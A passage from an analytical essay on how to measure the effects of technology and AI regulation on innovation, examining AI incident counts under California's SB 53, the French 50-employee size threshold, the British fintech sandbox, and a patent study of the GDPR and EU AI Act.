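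If California widens its definition of an incident, the count will rise even if models become safer, much as mandatory disclosure can raise the number of recorded data breaches. The incidents also led to new rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor ordered the rules in September amid alarm over the incidents. In November, the governor's office released next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for a tougher law. If the state tightens its law after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably have fewer incidents whatever the law does, as when factories are inspected after a bad year.

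Researchers can instead study events that happen more often and should come before harm. If a law halves events that happen 40 times a year, it takes only about 14 months before the law and 14 months after it to collect 68 of them. Near misses, meaning failures that caused no serious damage, are the obvious candidate. But a company finds most of its near misses by looking for them, so the number it reports will rise if it improves its monitoring and fall if it cuts its monitoring team. Even a large failure can escape the developer's notice at first. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity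 Integration Center*. These summaries could be a good source on near misses, but they are confidential.

Published safety frameworks are easy to count, and the number should rise in 2026 because SB 53 requires them, but their contents matter more. The law doesn't prescribe any particular standard, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants a stronger federal law, but the point seems right. Because the law holds companies to their own commitments, it also gives them a reason to promise less. KQED cites a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that many of them are quietly walking back earlier commitments.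 If the law contributed to that, the number of frameworks would rise as their promises weakened.

Audit findings are harder for companies to shape, and the Illinois law requires an outside audit every year. But the number of problems an auditor finds depends on how thoroughly the auditor looks. In New York City, two public bodies reviewed the same 32 companies, and one found 17 times as many possible violations as the other. If Illinois auditors report 30 problems in their first year and 15 in their second, the companies may have fixed half of them, or the auditors may have been less strict. Having a second auditor repeat a random sample of the audits each year would help distinguish these explanations.

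## Size thresholds and regulatory sandboxes

California, New York and Illinois regulate the same few frontier developers, so researchers have no unregulated firms to compare them with. Other rules create a comparison group. Some exempt firms below a certain size. Others let a regulator relax its requirements for selected firms while they test new products, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

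### Stopping at 49 employees

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied a size threshold in French labour law. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council to represent staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and a health and safety committee. Their 2021 summary, *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, also lists compulsory spending on training.

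The simplest way to study a size threshold is to compare firms just below it with firms just above it, which should be nearly identical apart from the rule. This works only if firms can't choose which side they are on. French firms can, and they bunch just below 50 employees, while American firms, which face no such threshold, do not. A French firm with 49 employees may have stopped growing to avoid the rules, while one with 51 wanted to grow enough to accept them. Comparing the two could make the rules appear to help innovation even if they caused the smaller firm to stop inventing.

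Aghion and colleagues instead looked at how innovation changes as firms approach the 50-employee threshold. They matched patents to the 1994–2007 tax records of 182,347 firms. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises again, but less steeply. They attribute the dip to a weaker incentive to innovate, since a good invention makes a firm grow, and growth would bring a firm with 49 employees large new costs.

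The dip alone is weak evidence, because firms that stay at 49 employees may be less inventive for other reasons. Aghion and colleagues therefore also tested how exporting manufacturers responded to growing demand in the foreign markets where they already sold. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. With the same growth, patents fell by about 3.7% at firms with 45 to 49 employees and rose by 1.4% at other firms. This 5.1-point gap has a standard error of 2.2 points. In theory, patents should rise less near the threshold, not fall, so the true gap is probably smaller.

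The missing patents were mostly minor ones. The dip is barely visible among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most. This makes sense if firms that take on the cost of crossing the 50-employee threshold want inventions big enough to let them grow well past it.

### From 49 employees to the whole economy

To estimate the effect on the whole French economy, Aghion and colleagues built a model in which the rules act like a tax on the profits of every firm above the line. The tax makes inventing less rewarding, so patents should rise less steeply with size above 50 employees than below. The ratio of the two slopes reveals the size of the tax:

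slope above ÷ slope below = (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

Here τ is the tax, and η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. They took η = 1.5 from earlier work, which makes the exponent 2. The slopes are 1.709 and 1.801, so (1 − τ)² = 1.709/1.801 = 0.949 and the tax is about 2.6%. They simulated the economy with and without this tax and found that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

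About four fifths of the estimated 5.7% loss in innovation comes from firms of a given size innovating less, mainly those well above the 50-employee threshold. The team acknowledges that this calculation extrapolates far from the threshold. The estimate also depends on a difference between two slopes of 0.092, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the data can't rule out that the slopes are the same. When the team allowed for this uncertainty, the middle half of their simulations gave losses between 1.0% and 10.5%. By the same calculation, the rules would increase innovation in roughly one simulation in five. The estimated loss also changes with η, from 9.2% when η is 1.3 to 2.9% when η is 2.

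Some of their other evidence supports a real effect on larger firms. The slope does not flatten at 50 employees in British or American data. Among exporting manufacturers, the team estimated the tax at about 6% both from the slopes and from the responses to foreign demand. The rules probably reduce innovation above the threshold, but 5.7% is a rough guess, and the evidence from firms close to 50 employees is much stronger.

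The model also estimates only the costs of the rules. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen write on the Indian news site ThePrint that the rules could still bring net benefits if society values job security highly enough.

### Thresholds in AI laws

Several AI laws have thresholds too. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and gives the model's developer extra duties.

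The French method needs many firms near the threshold, and very few AI developers are near the thresholds in AI law. For example, six models might finish training close to a computing threshold, each equally likely to fall on either side if the law didn't exist. If five or six end up below it, developers may be avoiding the law's duties, but chance alone would produce that result 11% of the time (7 ÷ 64).

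Developers can also adjust to stay below a threshold, as chemical companies can under REACH's tonnage deadlines. A developer could stop training slightly early and improve the model by methods that the official count leaves out. This would suggest that the duties are burdensome, but not that they reduce innovation, because the model might be just as good. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will come near a fixed threshold. Most of them will be followers, so studying them would reveal little about the leading laboratories.

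The AI Act's relief for small firms, which legislators extended to somewhat larger ones in July 2026, may be a better case. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the change because many of the trade group's members will outgrow the old limit long before they can afford a compliance department. The French results suggest that some of these firms would have stopped growing at the old limit, and that some may now stop at the new one. Researchers could compare firms that gained the relief with firms slightly too large for it. But the relief came before the main high-risk duties, so nobody will see how the newly relieved firms would have coped with the full duties.

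### The British sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in Britain, announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. It was for fintechs, which are firms that use new technology to offer financial products. The FCA chooses applicants whose product is new, would benefit British consumers, and needs the regulator's help. Each firm gets a case officer and tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months. The firm can then apply for permanent authorisation. More than 50 countries have since copied the idea.

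Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, compared firms that had entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that would enter later. The comparison was possible because firms entered in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants, and the main sample contains 56 of the accepted firms. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave nearly the same results.

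The 15% figure is the less reliable of the two. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the estimate depends on the unit of money. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, this measure rises by 13.8 if the data are in dollars and by 0.69 if they are in millions of dollars. The two results are also hard to reconcile, because if firms raised money 50% more often and the size of their deals stayed the same, they would raise 50% more capital, not 15%.

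### Selection or endorsement

Comparing early entrants with later ones removes the difference between firms that the FCA would accept and firms that it wouldn't, but not the effect of timing. A firm applies when it has a product ready to test, which is also when it needs money, and it may put off raising money until it gets in. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that funding was already changing before entry, but they could easily have missed such a change with a sample of 56 firms. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, especially those that narrowly missed out, but the FCA doesn't publish their names.

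The effect could also come from the FCA's endorsement, since investors may see admission as proof that a firm is sound, whether or not the testing helps it. Cornelli and colleagues accept this but think the sandbox also gives investors better information, because the gains were larger from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a firm. Those investors would also rely most on official approval, so the pattern fits either explanation. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law gained only about half as much, which suggests that the case officers' advice mattered.

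If the gain comes from advice, regulators could help more firms by advising more of them. If it comes from the FCA's endorsement, that endorsement loses its value once every firm has it, and some of the money might otherwise have gone to firms the FCA turned away.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and found no gain after entry. The firms that got in were already stronger than similar firms outside, with an average of about 22 employees against 11. They raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. The researchers conclude that the sandbox mainly selects good firms. However, the 95% interval for their estimate of the change in the chance of raising money runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, which includes the 3.1-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues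 found. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither is precise enough to settle the question.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that more start-ups appeared, and raised money, in an industry after one of its firms entered the sandbox. If entry caused this, comparing sandbox firms with others in the same industry understates the benefit. But the increase was statistically significant in only a few of the quarters they checked, and industries that are about to boom probably also produce more applicants.

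### What happened to the customers

Neither study measured whether the sandbox firms' products harmed or helped customers. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to do so. They found that about 75% of sandbox firms were still operating in 2022, compared with 60% of similar firms, but this doesn't show that customers benefited, because a firm can survive by overcharging them.

Allen (2025) argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that ten years of evidence covers only benefits to the firms, such as funding and patents. Allen cites the law professor Doug Sarro's work on a Canadian sandbox for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Regulators there kept platforms on special terms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox, and tended to act on unfamiliar risks only after customers had suffered serious harm. The case shows that researchers need to follow customers for years after a test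 ends, though a single case in a risky market doesn't show that sandboxes usually hurt customers.

People cite the British sandbox in arguments about regulation as a whole, despite the missing evidence on harm. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that safety rules need not slow down AI, and uses the 15% and 50% figures to call finance a "compelling precedent for regulation without sacrifice". But every firm in the study was regulated; the sandbox firms got extra help and a supervised trial, while the comparison firms faced the usual process. The sandbox firms' success suggests that help with the rules is valuable to firms, as one would expect if the ordinary rules were a burden. It supports Abiri's narrower point that the design of regulation matters, but not the claim that regulation itself helps innovation.

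Abiri also reports that sandbox firms got authorisation 40% faster and that those that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Both numbers come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025). The investment figure compares firms in general with firms that the FCA selected and that then finished testing, so much of the gap probably existed before the firms entered the sandbox.

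### Building the evaluation into the law

Legislators could make such studies much easier by planning the comparison before a law takes effect. The AI Act's sandboxes are an obvious opportunity because every member state must have one. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, and 16 had announced no plans, according to a count cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Legislators have since moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, according to Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Germany has tried a simulation, which its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes in *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

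Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk AI systems and ended by June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026) presents technical guides for complying with the AI Act as a main result. The guides may be useful, but they can't show whether the 12 firms did better, or their users worse, than they would have outside the sandbox.

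If a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, its regulator could admit firms by lottery. Suppose the FCA had admitted 118 of 236 suitable applicants this way. If the 3.1-point gain were real and lasted two years, about 54% of the winners and 40% of the losers would raise money in that time, and a comparison of the two groups would detect the difference about 60% of the time. With 12 winners and 12 losers, it would do so only about 10% of the time. If all 27 EU countries admitted 12 firms each by lottery and pooled their data, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 95%. Pooling would require similar sandboxes, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not yet adopted common rules for them.

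A lottery also needs plenty of applicants, and the AI Act's sandboxes may not attract them. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, points out that participants who act in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause, and get little else in return for close scrutiny. Regulators could add a third group that receives advice but no relaxed rules, to test whether the relaxed rules add anything to the advice. A report that Allen cites, from a United Nations adviser and a Cambridge research centre, found that regulators can answer most of the questions that sandboxes raise without live testing.

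For ordinary duties, legislators can assign start dates by lottery. New York City began enforcing its hiring-audit law for all employers on the same day. It could instead have randomly chosen which employers started in July 2023 and which a year later, using the second group as a comparison for that year. This works best for duties on the users of a technology, such as employers, schools and hospitals, because a software developer is likely to change its product for everyone at once. Firms in the first group might object to unequal treatment, but staged laws already treat firms unequally, and a lottery is at least hard to influence by lobbying. The AI Act's stages are less useful for comparison because legislators set them by type of product, so the early and late groups make different products.

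An enforcement agency can also inspect firms in random order without a change to the law, as California does with some workplace safety inspections. However, this measures only the effect of an inspection.

The EU still has time to collect baseline data before the AI Act's main high-risk duties begin in December 2027. During 2027, national authorities could survey a random sample of employers and schools about which AI systems they use, how often people complain about those systems, and how often staff overturn their decisions. The authorities should ask the same questions again after the duties begin rather than rely on reports that the law requires, which will change along with the law.

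Researchers also need access to the records. Regulators can protect trade secrets by letting approved researchers work with the data on a secure system. The FCA could do this now with its list of the more than 250 sandbox applications it rejected. Researchers could then compare firms that were narrowly accepted with firms that were narrowly rejected, and follow the customers of both groups.

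## Comparing countries' innovation records

Public arguments about technology rules usually compare countries rather than rely on size thresholds or lotteries. People argue that Europe's rules must be holding it back, because the EU regulates data, online platforms and AI strictly, the United States regulates them lightly, and most of the largest technology companies are American. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) describes US Vice President JD Vance telling the EU that its digital rules had made it "late to the race" in AI. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, thinks the European Commission has largely accepted this view. Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the EU was weakening the GDPR and delaying the AI Act.

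### Draghi's report and Bradford's reply

The most influential version of the argument is *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at the European Commission's request. The report finds that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. Europe's share of global technology revenue fell from 22% to 18% between 2013 and 2023, while America's rose from 30% to 38%. The report also counts about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, and argues that often only large foreign companies can afford to comply. Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (2024) cites the report to support the claim that regulation is one of the main barriers to European growth.

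The Draghi report itself attributes Europe's weakness first to a "static industrial structure" and second to regulation. Over two decades, America's biggest research spenders changed from car and drug makers to software and then digital companies, while car makers dominated in Europe throughout. Excluding the main computing and communications industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in America and 0.6% in Europe from 2000 to 2019. Many of the regulatory problems Draghi criticises come from differences between national rules, which an EU law can reduce.

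Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that Europe lags behind the United States in technology because of a fragmented single market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent, not because of regulation. Her best evidence is that Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, while Europe regulated the digital economy lightly until about 2010. The GDPR and the AI Act therefore can't explain why such companies started in America, though they could have widened the gap since.

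Bradford's explanation has the same weakness as the one she rejects. Europe and America have differed for decades in regulation and in all four of her factors, so comparing them can't show how much each one matters. Some of her factors, including bankruptcy and immigration law, are also legal rules, so part of the dispute is about which rules hold back innovation.

The comparison with America may also use the wrong counterfactual. Bradford cites the Commission's assessment that, without the AI Act, member states would have passed their own AI laws. If so, the Act's effect is the difference between having one European law and having differing national ones, which a comparison with a country that has no such law can't measure.

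### Patents before and after three EU laws

Tomić and Dragičević tested the popular argument directly in a July 2026 London School of Economics discussion paper. They examined the GDPR, the AI Act and the Green Deal, the climate programme that the EU announced in December 2019. For each, they compared the average yearly number of European Patent Office applications in a related technology before and after.

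| Law and technology | Years compared | EU | US | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy technology | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal, climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| Green Deal, batteries | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +55.2% | +40.1% | +124.9% |
| AI Act, core AI | 2016–20 and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

They conclude that EU rules did not suppress innovation, because European patents never fell and grew faster than American ones in climate technology and AI. But patents in these fields were growing nearly everywhere, so a law could have slowed patenting a lot without causing a fall. For every 100 European privacy patents before the law, there were 123 in 2019–22. If they had kept pace with American ones, there would have been 147, so the actual number is about 17% short of that.

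The EU's lead also depends on comparing it with the United States. In all four rows, European patents grew more slowly than the rest of the world's. Tomić and Dragičević nevertheless write that the EU did not lag "the United States or other comparators".

European law can also affect the American figures, because American firms apply to the European Patent Office to protect their inventions in Europe. If the GDPR led European businesses to buy more security software, American firms would have had more reason to apply there, and the European shortfall would partly reflect demand that the law created.

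The choice of technology is a more basic problem. The privacy patents cover computer security and cryptography, which the GDPR encourages firms to use. Critics worry about products that depend on personal data, such as targeted advertising and personalised apps, which mostly fall into other patent classes or are not patented. Encryption research could therefore grow while the law held back much other innovation. A rise in climate patents, like one in patents on CFC substitutes, could also come from redirected research rather than more research overall.

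### The quality filter and the AI Act's date

Europe's 24.8-point shortfall in privacy patent growth becomes a 27-point lead over the United States when Tomić and Dragičević count only high-quality patents. They define these as patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. European patents in this group grew by 70.9% and American ones by 44.2%. Tomić and Dragičević suggest that the GDPR discouraged low-value applications and left serious research intact.

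The filter selects for cross-border work rather than quality. It accepts a joint invention by a German and a French firm but rejects one by a Californian and a Texan firm, however good it is. The filter is supposed to approximate "triadic" patents, which protect one invention in Europe, the United States and Japan, but an all-American team can apply in all three places. European cross-border research may simply have grown, perhaps helped by EU grants, which often require partners from several countries.

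The growth rates don't fit the explanation about low-value applications very well either. European privacy patents grew by 22.6% overall, while those that passed the filter grew by 70.9%. The number that failed the filter could have fallen only if those that passed made up more than 32% of the total before the law (22.6 ÷ 70.9). If the patents that passed made up 15%, the rest still grew by about 14%.

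The AI Act result can't measure the Act's effect, because Tomić and Dragičević treat the law as starting in 2021, when it was only a proposal, and their data end that year. Much of the research behind the 2021 applications probably took place before a draft existed.

Comparing one year with the average of the previous five also favours whichever place was already growing faster. By this method, a region whose AI patents grew by a steady 28% a year from 2016 to 2021 would show a rise of 97%, and one with steady growth of 23% a year would show a rise of 78%. Those are almost exactly the European and American figures, so the EU's lead could have arisen without anything changing in 2021.

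### A synthetic Europe

Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic control for the EU from a pool of 11 countries. For the GDPR, the best mix was 70% United States and 30% Japan, which matched the EU's earlier record well. Afterwards, the EU's "privacy-tech share" was 4.6 points below the mix. When they ran the same analysis on each of the 11 countries, two showed a larger fall, so the EU ranked third out of 12. That gives a p-value of 3/12, or 0.25, which is the probability of ranking at least that high by chance.

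This test could not have reached the usual 5% level. Even if the GDPR had wiped out European privacy technology, the EU could only have ranked first out of 12, giving a p-value of 1/12, or 8.3%. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 comparison countries. The p-value of 0.25 is therefore no evidence that the effect was small, and the estimated effect is a loss. Tomić and Dragičević fairly describe the estimate as consistent with a compliance burden, but their discussion lists the synthetic control among the tests that support their conclusion of no suppression.

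Another flaw in the ranking is that two of the 11 countries, Britain and Norway, also apply the GDPR. If they were the two with larger falls than the EU, excluding them would put the EU first of ten, with a p-value of 0.10. If both had smaller falls than the EU, excluding them would leave it third of ten, with a p-value of 0.30.

The outcome measure may also exaggerate the loss. Privacy patents are only about 2.6% of the whole patent database, so the 4.6-point fall is very unlikely to be in their share of European patents. It is probably in Europe's share of the world's privacy patents, in which case any share Europe loses goes to other countries. If Europe's share falls by 3 points and America's rises by 3, the synthetic Europe, which is 70% American, rises by 2.1 points, and the estimated loss is 5.1 points.

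The other two results are weaker. No mix of countries matched Europe's early lead in climate technology, and the closest comparison available was the United States alone. Tomić and Dragičević rightly say that the resulting gain of 12.4 points is not an estimate of the Green Deal's effect. The 3.8-point gain for the AI Act again rests on a single year.

They regard the GDPR as their cleanest case because the EU passed it without matching subsidies. The Green Deal came with a €1 trillion investment plan and the AI Act with a €43 billion programme for computer chips, so patent counts can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the money. But the GDPR analysis did badly in two of their own checks. One raised a concern about whether trends were parallel before the law. The other, a placebo test on green patents, found a statistically significant effect (t = 2.29), although a privacy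 law should not affect those patents.

### What explains the gap in research spending

Tomić and Dragičević estimate that regulation explains only 1.7% of the gap between European and American research spending. Their regression covers 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and estimates how much of the gap is associated with each of six differences. Of the other five, fragmented capital markets account for 51%, the mix of industries for 48%, public research spending for 34%, venture capital for 12% and market integration for 8%.

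These shares add up to about 155%, so the 1.7% isn't a share of a total. The stated reason is that the factors overlap, which makes it hard to divide the gap between them. The measure of regulation is also too general to capture technology regulation. It is an OECD index of product market regulation, which mainly covers barriers to competition across the whole economy. A country could adopt the GDPR and the AI Act without its score changing much.

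The method would also hide the kind of harm Draghi describes. His report argues that rules stop young technology companies from growing, which would leave Europe with a smaller technology industry and less demand for venture capital. The regression treats both as causes separate from regulation. If regulation caused half of Europe's industrial disadvantage, the table would still put all 48% under industry, and regulation's true share would be at least 24%. Nobody knows whether half is realistic, but the regression can't rule it out.

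Tomić and Dragičević also say that the gap in research spending widened steadily from 2005 to 2023, with no acceleration around any of the laws. Their own figures show something else:

| | 2005 | 2015–17 | 2018–20 | 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lead in research spending, as a share of GDP | 0.82 points | 0.80 points | 1.08 points | 1.33 points |

European research spending rose from 1.98% of GDP in 2015–17 to 2.22% in 2021–23, while American spending rose much faster, from 2.78% to 3.55%. The gap between them, which was the same in 2015–17 as in 2005, therefore grew by more than half a point in about six years. The GDPR took effect near the start of that growth, so a critic could use a chart of the gap to make a very persuasive case against the regulation, even though European spending rose too.

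Data on digital services suggest that the mix of industries could explain much of this. European firms in that industry spent between 15% and 18% as much on research as American firms throughout 2010–2022, with no visible break in 2018, when the GDPR took effect. If American firms doubled their spending from $120 billion to $240 billion and European firms stayed at a sixth of the American level, rising from $20 billion to $40 billion, the gap would grow from $100 billion to $200 billion even though both grew at the same rate. The fairly steady ratio is better evidence against a large GDPR effect than the patent comparisons are. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, since a fall from 18% to 15% would mean that Europe had lost a sixth of its relative spending.

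Their evidence against a European brain drain is weaker. More AI patents pair inventors living in America with European applicants than the reverse, and they interpret this as talent flowing to Europe. But a French researcher who moves to California counts as an American inventor, so the data don't capture the emigration that the brain drain argument is about. European companies with laboratories in America would also produce this pattern. The trend, moreover, favors America. From 2018 to 2022, patents by European inventors for American applicants rose from 33.5 to 76.6, while those by American inventors for European applicants rose only from 80.9 to 98.3.

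### Claims of harm have the same weaknesses

These problems don't strengthen the popular argument, because studies that find harm at the country level share them. In *AI in Business*, the master's thesis on France and Britain, Ion (2025) estimated that AI regulation lowered the share of businesses using AI by 35 percentage points. By Draghi's figures, only 30% of large businesses and 7% of smaller ones in the EU had adopted AI in 2023, so a 35-point drop would exceed both adoption rates unless the thesis defines adoption much more broadly. Most of the AI Act's duties also hadn't taken effect when Ion finished in June 2025.

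Tomić and Dragičević use almost the same comparison to support the opposite conclusion. They report that AI patents grew by 87% in the EU and 51% in Britain, and say this strengthens the case against the popular view. Patents and business adoption could move in different directions, but neither result can be attributed to a law whose main duties had not yet taken effect.

Adding countries helps less than one might expect, because the GDPR took effect across the EU at the same time, so the EU countries amount to roughly one experiment. *Data Governance and Digital Development* (Min, 2025), another master's thesis, compared 24 OECD countries from 2015 to 2019 and found that venture investment in the EU's digital sector fell after the GDPR. The American boom that complicates other comparisons of venture deals affects this one too. Min found no conclusive effect on trade or jobs. These results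 prove neither that the GDPR did harm nor that it left trade and jobs unaffected.

The state of an industry can also affect its laws. Tomić and Dragičević counted 17 EU policy documents on AI and found that European AI patents rose with the running total, which they attribute to inventors responding to signals from policymakers. But their coefficient of 0.422 on the logarithm of patents implies 52% more patents with each additional document (e^0.422 ≈ 1.52), and about 1,300 times as many with all 17. That increase is too large for policy documents to have caused. Officials probably write more about a technology when it is already booming.

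The popular argument that strict rules weaken a country's technology industry may also reverse cause and effect. Bradford reports that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta spent more than $55 million lobbying the US government in 2021, and thinks such lobbying partly explains why America regulates technology so little. A country with few technology giants has fewer companies to lobby against strict rules, so strict rules and a weak technology industry would go together even if the rules did no harm.

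The EU's current loosening of its rules will create this problem again. European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act among the concerns in Draghi's report. *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*, from the European Commission, presents the January 2025 plan for reviving growth as building on that report. Draghi also recommended doubling the EU's research programme to €200 billion over seven years. If Europe's AI industry grows quickly by 2030, supporters of deregulation will credit the looser rules, but any new public money and cheaper AI tools from abroad would have helped too.

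Spillovers also distort country comparisons. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act imposes heavy costs on American firms, and Bradford notes that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft offer GDPR protections to users worldwide. America's innovation record therefore probably reflects some of the costs of European laws, so comparing Europe with America understates those costs. Investment that moves from Europe to America has the opposite effect, making the costs look larger.

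### What country records can still do

Country data can still help rule out extreme claims. If the GDPR had halved European research on privacy technology, European patents would have grown by about 145% without it (1.226 ÷ 0.5 = 2.45), three times as fast as American ones. That is hard to believe, so a loss of half is very unlikely. A loss of 17%, which the simple comparison with America implies, remains possible. Dates can also rule out causes. For example, Bradford points out that Google and Facebook appeared before Europe's strict digital laws.

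Comparisons between countries also help researchers decide what to study. The finding that most of the productivity gap lies in computing and communications suggests comparing industries within Europe, as the triple-difference study of venture deals did.

Privacy laws outside Europe may offer a better test than the GDPR alone. Many countries have adopted them at different dates, so a study of staggered adoption would have many regulated countries instead of one bloc. The comparison would still be difficult because the GDPR already bound many of these countries' exporters before their own laws began, and because governments may pass privacy laws when their digital industries are growing fast.

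Researchers can limit their freedom to choose among results by publishing their plan before they see the data. In the LSE study, European privacy patents grew 25 points less than American ones, 18 points less than those of the rest of the world, or 27 points more than American ones after the quality filter. Any of these figures could be presented as the main finding. Researchers studying the AI Act's high-risk duties still have time before December 2027 to set the start date, the outcome and a list of at least 19 comparison countries, and to state the smallest effect that the test could detect.
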